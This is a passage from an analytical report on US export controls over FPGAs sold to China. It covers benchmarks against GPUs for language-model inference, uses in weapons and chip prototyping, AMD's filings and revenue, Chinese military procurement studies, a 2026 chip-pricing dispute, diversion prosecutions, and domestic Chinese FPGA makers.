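By late 2025, He and colleagues found that an A100 with optimised software ran 2 to 6.4 times as fast as the leading FPGA designs, with similar or better energy efficiency. They tried to speed up FPGAs by replacing most multiplications with lookups in tables of precomputed results, since FPGAs have plenty of memory spread across the chip. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, their AMD V80 card was 1.21 times as fast as an A100 using 8-bit weights, and at least three times as energy-efficient. They estimated that the V80 would run a 32-billion-parameter model at only 0.8 times the speed of an A100 using 4-bit weights. Converting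 the small model also took about ten hours on an A100, so the method still requires a GPU.

*FlexLLM* (2026) reports that a U280 ran a 1-billion-parameter Llama model 1.29 times as fast as an A100. The comparison favors the U280 because it used mostly 4-bit weights, while the A100 used 16-bit weights. The A100 was faster when the prompt was long and the answer short, because processing the prompt (prefill) depends on arithmetic throughput.

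The newest of these studies, *Cruella* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, November 2026), compared an AMD U55C FPGA card with an Nvidia A40, a GPU of the same generation as the A100 but with less memory bandwidth. Both used the same 4-bit weights. The A40 generated tokens 2.7 times as fast on average with 512 tokens of context, and 4.2 times as fast with about 16,000. The FPGA card used less energy per token in all but one case.

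*SymbolicLight V2* (2026) reports the opposite result on speed, for a model designed for low-energy hardware. Its FPGA generated 643 tokens a second, against 407 for an RTX 5090, a recent consumer GPU, and used about a ninth of the energy per token. However, the FPGA used integers while the GPU used 32-bit floating point, which was not the GPU's most efficient setting. The result shows that a model and an FPGA circuit designed together can beat a fast GPU on short, single requests, but not that the FPGA would win with the models most people use.

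### Why these results do not carry over to training or large-scale serving

At batch size one, the chip must fetch every weight from memory to generate each token, and it uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed, and most of a GPU's arithmetic units sit idle. By Dai and colleagues' figures, the A100 has about four times the U280's memory bandwidth (1,935 GB/s versus 460 GB/s) but 25 times its peak 8-bit arithmetic throughput.

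A company serving many users processes their requests in batches, so each weight it fetches from memory is used for every request in the batch. With 8-bit weights, each byte fetched requires two operations per user. The A100 can perform about 320 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so it can serve about 160 users at once before arithmetic limits its speed. The U280 reaches that point at about 27 users based on its peak figure, and at about nine at the 225 MHz clock speed of the actual design. These estimates ignore the memory traffic for each user's conversation. Dai and colleagues saw this effect in their tests, where the FPGA's advantage shrank as the batch grew.

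Clock speed explains much of the gap. The V80 design by He and colleagues ran at 250 MHz, compared with 1,065 MHz for the A100. At 250 MHz, they put the V80's peak at 25 TOPS. The 2022 data sheet lists 107 to 157 TOPS for the Versal HBM series, which includes the V80's chip, but that figure also counts multipliers built from lookup tables. A legal score based on theoretical peak performance can therefore overstate what a working FPGA design achieves.

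Training puts FPGAs at a greater disadvantage because it processes thousands of tokens at once, so its speed depends mostly on arithmetic. It also needs far more memory. A common method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, or 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. Holding that in fast memory would take 14 U280 cards or two A100s. *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization* (2025) describes small-scale training on an FPGA with a heavily compressed model. The GPU used for comparison consumed about 1.3 times as much energy as the FPGA, but the FPGA took longer, which the paper attributes to the FPGA's clock speed.

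Large models also have to run across many chips that constantly exchange data. Yang and colleagues mention Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, its weights would fill about 175 U280 cards or 18 A100s. AMD's guide lists 2.48 terabits a second of transceiver bandwidth for the VC1902, or 310 GB/s, about half the A100's 600 GB/s. The bigger difficulties are the number of FPGAs needed and the need for designers to build much of the communication circuitry that Nvidia supplies ready-made.

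*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes DFX, a system that links four U280s to run GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, at about 120 tokens a second. It also describes the best precedent for FPGAs at scale, Microsoft's Project Brainwave, which served neural networks for Bing and Azure in real time on Intel FPGAs. Brainwave shows that a company with enough engineers can run FPGAs in data centers, but it was designed to respond quickly, which suits FPGAs much better than training does.

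The survey names programming tools as the main obstacle to using FPGAs. *FlexLLM* offers a library of ready-made circuit parts to reduce the work, but the 1-billion-parameter model still took about four person-weeks, plus one more for compression. A GPU owner can often load a new model into existing software the same day.

The extra cost of using FPGAs depends on which resource limits the task. Dai and colleagues priced the U280 at about $8,000 and the A100 at about $17,000. Matching one A100's memory bandwidth would take about $34,000 worth of U280s, twice the price of the GPU. Matching its peak arithmetic throughput would take 25 cards costing $200,000, about twelve times the price of the GPU, not counting servers or networking.

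The best defense of the substitution claim is that a government might accept such a premium, as CSIS's argument about weaker chips implies, but this would make sense only if the government had no better alternative to the restricted chips. CSIS notes that the Chinese foundry SMIC made a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023. A country with that capacity can make fixed AI processors, which are a more direct way to get large numbers of weaker AI chips.

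### Weapons and sensors

Weapons often need a small amount of AI computing within tight limits on power, weight and delay. A drone that recognizes vehicles in a video feed runs a small model on one stream of images, which is close to the batch-size-one conditions in which FPGAs do well. The FPGA can also process the raw camera or radar signal before it reaches the model.

Xilinx projected that the VE2302 would deliver its 31 TOPS on 15 to 20 watts, and listed unmanned aircraft among the uses for its AI Edge chips. AMD's product brief for the second generation adds mission computing and target detection and tracking. US weapons, including the Javelin anti-tank missile and the F-35 fighter, already use FPGAs for other purposes, according to the Atlantic Council's *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks*.

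The AI limits do not cover a chip like the VE2302, whose TPP is far below 1,600. The older FPGA entry, 3A001.a.7, may not cover it either, because its eight transceivers run at about 32 Gb/s each, for a total of about 260 Gb/s, roughly half the entry's threshold. The VE2802 has 32 such transceivers and is well above that threshold. The VE2302 could go to a civilian customer in China without a license, unless its encryption features or some other entry triggers a license requirement.

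This is a serious objection to judging FPGAs only against data-center GPUs, but it does not show that FPGAs can substitute for them. A missile has no room or power for a B200, so an FPGA in its guidance system does not replace one. Low-power GPU modules such as Nvidia's Jetson line are closer rivals. Xilinx advertised that its VE2302 processed 3.3 times as many images per second per watt as a Jetson AGX Xavier, but this was the vendor's own comparison and relied on projected power.

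### Testing new AI chips on FPGAs

Fixing a mistake in a chip after manufacture can take months and require paying for a new production run, so engineers test the design first. They can simulate it in software, but for a large chip the simulation may run millions of times slower than the real chip. In FPGA prototyping, they load the design into one or more FPGAs, which behave like the chip but run more slowly, often at tens of megahertz. That is fast enough to start an operating system and run an AI model. Emulators do a similar job, with better tools for stopping the design and inspecting its internal signals. Some use racks of FPGAs, and others use custom processors.

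*Efficient Kernel Mapping and Comprehensive System Evaluation of LLM Acceleration* (2025) evaluates a new type of accelerator by running Qwen3 language models on an FPGA prototype. The main bottleneck was data transfer between the accelerator and its host computer, which tests of individual calculations often miss. A design can also start as an FPGA product and later become a fixed chip, or ASIC. He et al. say theirs could do so once engineers replace the FPGA-specific parts.

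Prototyping needs a lot of logic and many connections. AMD's *Versal Premium VP1902 Adaptive SoC* (2023) describes a chip with 18.5 million logic cells, more than nine times as many as the VC1902. It has 6,864 DSP slices, fewer than half as many as the Premium chip with the most DSP slices in the 2022 data sheet.

Even a chip of that size cannot hold a whole data-center AI processor, so engineers split the design across several FPGAs. Signals that cross between FPGAs must share pins or transceivers. Suppose 20,000 signals leave an FPGA through 1,000 pins. Each pin must carry 20 signals in turn every clock cycle, so at 1 Gb/s per pin the design can run no faster than 50 MHz. This limit doubles if the number of pins doubles, and it does not depend on the number of multipliers.

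The older entry, 3A001.a.7, sets limits on pins and transceivers and therefore fits prototyping much better than TPP does. Premium chips in the 2022 data sheet have 48 to 168 transceivers. A chip with 48 needs only 10.4 Gb/s per transceiver to reach the entry's limit and so require a license for China.

Scaling up the VC1902's published rates by the number of logic cells and DSP slices suggests that the VP1902 could reach about 320 TOPS at 8 bits, for a TPP of roughly 2,560. The same method gives 208 TOPS for the largest Premium chip in the data sheet, close to the published 206. About 85 percent of the VP1902's estimated TPP comes from multipliers that could be built from its lookup tables, but a prototyping customer would fill those tables with the design under test.

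Of the three claims, the one about prototyping has the strongest engineering support. But losing access to the largest FPGAs would probably slow Chinese designers rather than stop them. They could spread a design over more of the smaller FPGAs, reuse equipment they already own, or use emulators built on custom processors. Even after testing a design successfully, they would still need a foundry able and allowed to make the chip.

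## Company filings, purchase records and diversion cases

Engineering tests show what a Chinese buyer could do with FPGAs. Company filings, military contracts and court cases partly show what buyers in China have ordered or obtained, and what the controls have cost the seller.

### The Huawei loss and Beijing's merger conditions

Xilinx's clearest loss came from a restriction on a customer, Huawei, before US export controls set any limit on AI performance. In May 2019 BIS added Huawei, which used FPGAs in its mobile-phone base stations, to the Entity List. By October Xilinx had removed Huawei from its sales forecasts. Xilinx's revenue fell from $833 million in the September quarter to $723 million in the next quarter.

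The $110 million difference is only a rough estimate of the loss, because Xilinx had stopped some shipments to Huawei months earlier and blamed part of the decline on slower spending on 5G networks.

China's competition regulator approved AMD's purchase of Xilinx in January 2022, with conditions. AMD had to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It could not force buyers of its processors to also buy Xilinx FPGAs, and it had to keep the FPGAs compatible with other companies' processors.

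These conditions do not override US law, so AMD still needs a license for any chip that BIS controls. But they could put the company in a difficult position if Beijing treated a refusal to ship as discrimination. In 2026, China's State Council issued two decrees that let the authorities act against foreign companies for helping to carry out other countries' export controls. AMD says in its quarterly report for the period to June 27, 2026 that these decrees could also subject it to contradictory legal obligations.

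### When AMD began to list FPGAs as restricted

After the October 2022 rule, AMD's warnings to investors about AI chip controls centered on GPUs such as the Instinct MI250, but later filings also cover FPGAs. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter to March 28, says that the October 2023 requirements prevent it from shipping "certain AMD Versal™ FPGAs" to China without a license. The June report repeats the wording. The timing is consistent with BIS's decision in 2023 to drop the transfer-rate test, which few FPGAs could meet.

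AMD said in its annual report of early 2024 that some Versal chips needed a license and that others needed a notice to BIS 25 days before shipment, under License Exception NAC. If AMD applied the rules as written, the chips that needed a license meet the criteria of the stricter paragraph, 3A090.a, and the company does not regard them as exempt from it.

The best practical evidence against the blank-chip claim is that AMD, the largest FPGA supplier, has calculated scores for its own reconfigurable chips and concluded that some exceed the limits. But the 2026 filings do not name the models, so outsiders cannot check the calculation or tell how much AMD used to earn from them in China.

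### What the revenue figures leave out

AMD billed customers in China and Hong Kong about $7.75 billion in fiscal 2025, or 22.4% of its revenue, according to China Money Network's *AMD Shares Slide as China Firmware Allegations Put Lisa Su Under Scrutiny* (2026). That total covers all AMD products, including laptop and server processors. For 2026, the June report gives only the international share of revenue, which was 72% in the first half of the year.

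Most of the former Xilinx business is in AMD's Embedded segment. The third-quarter figure in the table comes from a Chinese news report on AMD's results, 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), and the other figures come from AMD.

| Period | Embedded revenue, worldwide | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $3.5 billion | −3% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | $950 million | +3% |
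| First quarter 2026 | $873 million | +6% |
| Second quarter 2026 | $977 million | +19% |
| Third quarter 2026 | $1,109 million | +29% |

AMD does not report FPGA sales to China separately, and its figures by segment and by billing location are not enough to calculate them. The Embedded segment also includes ordinary processors, and the Data Center segment includes FPGAs for data centers. Even if Chinese customers had bought everything the Embedded segment sold in 2025, those sales would be less than half of AMD's billings in China and Hong Kong.

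AMD assigns international sales by the billing location of its direct customers, which adds to the uncertainty about where its products end up. A distributor in Hong Kong may sell to a factory in Vietnam, and one in Singapore may sell to a factory in Shenzhen.

Changes in Embedded revenue don't measure the effect of the controls either. Revenue fell from $5.3 billion in 2023 to about $3.6 billion in 2024, just after BIS tightened the rules, but customers around the world were using up chips they had stockpiled during the earlier shortage. AMD also attributed the smaller decline in 2025 to customers' inventories. It attributed the growth in the first half of 2026 to stronger demand across its markets, while the controls on Versal chips were still in force.

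AMD has reported the size of one loss from export controls, but that loss was on GPUs rather than FPGAs. In April 2025 the US government imposed a license requirement that covered the Instinct MI308, a data-center GPU. AMD recorded about $440 million in net inventory and related charges for the year. It later obtained some licenses and sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the fourth quarter. Those sales were about 5% of AMD's China and Hong Kong total for 2025, so a rise in that total could come entirely from GPUs.

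### Xilinx chips in Chinese military contracts

Purchase records can show who wanted the chips, which revenue figures cannot. The best-known study is *Silicon Twist*, published in June 2022 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It looks for AI chips in contracts that units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defense companies awarded in 2020.

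CSET found 24 relevant contracts among about 66,000 public records, according to ASCF's *Chinese Military Using US Semiconductors to Train Combat AI*. In those contracts, it identified 97 individual AI chips, nearly all from four US designers: Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi. Its summary gives no separate share for Xilinx. The researchers found no public orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei's HiSilicon.

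The study shows that Chinese military buyers ordered US-designed chips, including Xilinx's, but not that the FPGAs ran AI. CSET describes AI chips as the kind that developers use to train advanced machine learning systems, though FPGAs are poorly suited to training. A military laboratory might equally have wanted them for radar or communications.

The quantities are also small. If the 97 chips were single units and all were Alveo U280s, their combined peak performance would be about half that of one Nvidia B200. Public contracts are unlikely to include the most sensitive purchases, so the true total could be far larger. CSET calls the study a "limited view" of the military's access to AI chips.

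The contracts all date from 2020, so they can't be used to judge whether the later controls worked. CSET argued in the study that rules based on the buyer's identity were probably insufficient, because the PLA often bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies that could obtain US chips themselves. It suggested controls based on the chip's technical features, and BIS introduced performance limits of this kind four months later.

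CSET has since examined a much larger set of documents. *China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026) draws on thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024, according to CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026). These requests postdate the first AI chip controls, so they are better evidence of current demand. However, a request for proposals records what a unit hopes to buy, so it is weaker evidence than a contract that the unit obtained a particular chip, and even a contract does not prove delivery.

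The newer research has entered the debate in Congress. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* drew lessons from the procurement documents shortly before a House committee was due to discuss several export control bills in April 2026. Their argument concerns advanced US computing as a whole and does not establish that the PLA turned to FPGAs when it could not get GPUs, which the substitution claim requires.

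### The RFSoC dispute of September 2026

In September 2026 a dispute began over a Chinese crowdfunding project for a radio system built around a Xilinx RFSoC, the XCZU47DR. Dylan Patel, founder of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote on social media that the US government should investigate AMD for treason. 快科技's *分析师向AMD开炮* ("Analyst opens fire on AMD", 2026), a Chinese technology news report, covers his argument and the replies.

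The chip has eight converters that sample radio signals five billion times a second. Engineers use such chips in radar, satellite links, mobile networks and test equipment. The converters place the chip under 3A001.a.14, so it needs a license for China. 快科技 reports that BIS almost always refuses these licenses.

Patel's accusation rested on three prices:

- **US list price:** $36,000.
- **Price for US companies that buy in volume:** about $4,000 to $5,000.
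- **Price quoted to the Chinese project:** about $1,000.

He concluded that AMD was selling a military chip in China for a quarter of what American customers paid. Delivery times seemed to support this conclusion, since authorized distributors in the United States and Europe were quoting 40 to 52 weeks for the chip, while the project promised to ship finished systems on November 6.

AMD said in a statement to Tom's Hardware that the case involved no direct sale or shipment by the company and that any shipment to a restricted region would violate its policies (Shilov, 2026, *Leading semiconductor analyst says AMD should be investigated for 'treason'*). It also said that it investigates suspected diversion, reports any violations it finds and stops doing business with the companies responsible. Patel replied that the chip's presence in China at that price showed a serious gap in the controls,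 whoever had sold it.

Other critics challenged his description of the chip. One said most units go to telecoms companies. Another pointed out that a part can meet military specifications without being a military chip, because the higher price often pays for certifying otherwise identical silicon. A third put the current price in China at about $800 and said that FPGAs pass through many distributors and middlemen, so a low price there does not show what AMD charged.

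The last objection is the strongest one against Patel's accusation, since he offered no invoice, shipping record or serial number that traced the chips to AMD. His broader point about the controls is better supported. If the license requirement were making the chip scarce in China, buyers there should be paying more than American companies, not less. A quote of $1,000 suggests that sellers had plenty of stock, if the chips were genuine and the quote was real.

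It remains unproven where the chips came from, whether they were new, whether anyone broke the law in moving them, and how many reached China. Manufacturers have sold this chip family worldwide since about 2020, and a license exception allows some exports to commercial buyers in Country Group B. A chip could therefore leave the United States legally and later reach China without the required license.

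The case is also a poor test of the AI limits. The XCZU47DR has 4,272 DSP slices, compared with 9,024 in the Alveo U280, which has a TPP of about 200. Scaled by DSP slices, the RFSoC's TPP would be roughly 95, far below the 1,600 at which 3A090 begins to apply. The chip's military value comes from its ability to handle radio signals.

Hunterbrook Media made a second allegation against AMD in November, reporting that it had found AMD firmware in updates for servers made by IEIT Systems, a Chinese company on the Entity List. China Money Network notes that Hunterbrook did not establish how the firmware got there, and that a fund affiliated with Hunterbrook stood to profit if AMD's shares fell. The report concerned server processors and contains no evidence about FPGAs.

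### Diversion and a prosecution in Connecticut

Diversion is when a product reaches a buyer or a use that the export rules do not permit. It can happen without the manufacturer's knowledge, especially when the product changes hands several times. AMD tells investors that it sells through several layers of distributors and resellers, and that it screens customers and audits distributors but may not be able to eliminate the risk of diversion.

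Court cases are stronger evidence than price quotes because prosecutors must identify the goods, the people and the intended destination. In December 2015, federal agents in Connecticut arrested three Chinese electronics dealers who had come to collect Xilinx chips with military and space uses. They had no export license, although their American contact had told them the chips required one. All three later pleaded guilty, one to attempting to export the chips illegally.

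The case shows that buyers in China wanted controlled Xilinx chips enough for dealers to take serious legal risks. The chips were valuable because they tolerated radiation, and the arrests came almost seven years before the first AI chip limits. A single prosecution also doesn't show how common diversion is, because schemes that investigators never discover leave no court record.

### Chinese FPGA makers

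Chinese customers can also buy FPGAs from domestic suppliers, including Gowin, Anlogic, Pango Microsystems and Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. By 2025, Shanghai Fudan was selling large 28-nanometre FPGAs and developing a more advanced generation. Xilinx had introduced 28-nanometre FPGAs more than a decade earlier, and AMD's Versal chips use 7-nanometre technology.

Lagging in chip technology matters less for FPGAs than for data-center GPUs. Kidd, Lee and Schneier note in their Atlantic Council report *Securing a Silicon Pathway* (2025) that manufacturers often keep an FPGA in production for more than 20 years. Many products therefore need only older chips, and China is rapidly adding factories that can make them. Kidd, Lee and Schneier expect this expansion to lower FPGA costs but create new security and supply risks for US companies.

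Long product lives protect AMD's existing sales, because an equipment maker that has designed a product around a Xilinx chip has little reason to redo the work. But if that maker chooses a Chinese chip for its next product, AMD may lose the business for many years.

BIS added Shanghai Fudan to the Entity List in September 2025. The listing restricts supplies to the company, such as US design software and components. It does not stop Shanghai Fudan from selling its own FPGAs to Chinese customers, although it may make more advanced ones harder to develop.

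AMD argues that US restrictions help its Chinese competitors by making it easier for them to develop and sell alternatives. This is plausible, since a customer that cannot count on a US license has good reason to find a local supplier. The Huawei listing gave even companies that could still buy freely a reason to do so, by showing how suddenly supply could end. But AMD has a commercial interest in looser controls, and its filings contain no figures for FPGA customers lost to Chinese suppliers.

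Supporters of controls can answer that Beijing was already subsidizing domestic chips before 2019 and would have continued anyway. The growth of Gowin and Anlogic gives this argument some support, because both companies built their businesses mainly on small and medium-sized FPGAs, many of which US suppliers could ship to ordinary Chinese customers without a license. License requirements cannot directly explain growth in that part of the market, though fear of future restrictions might.

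If Chinese makers gained market share much faster among FPGAs that need a US license than among those that do not, the controls would be a likely cause. Sales figures for each group would help to test this, but AMD's published accounts do not report FPGA sales separately from other products or break them down by license status.
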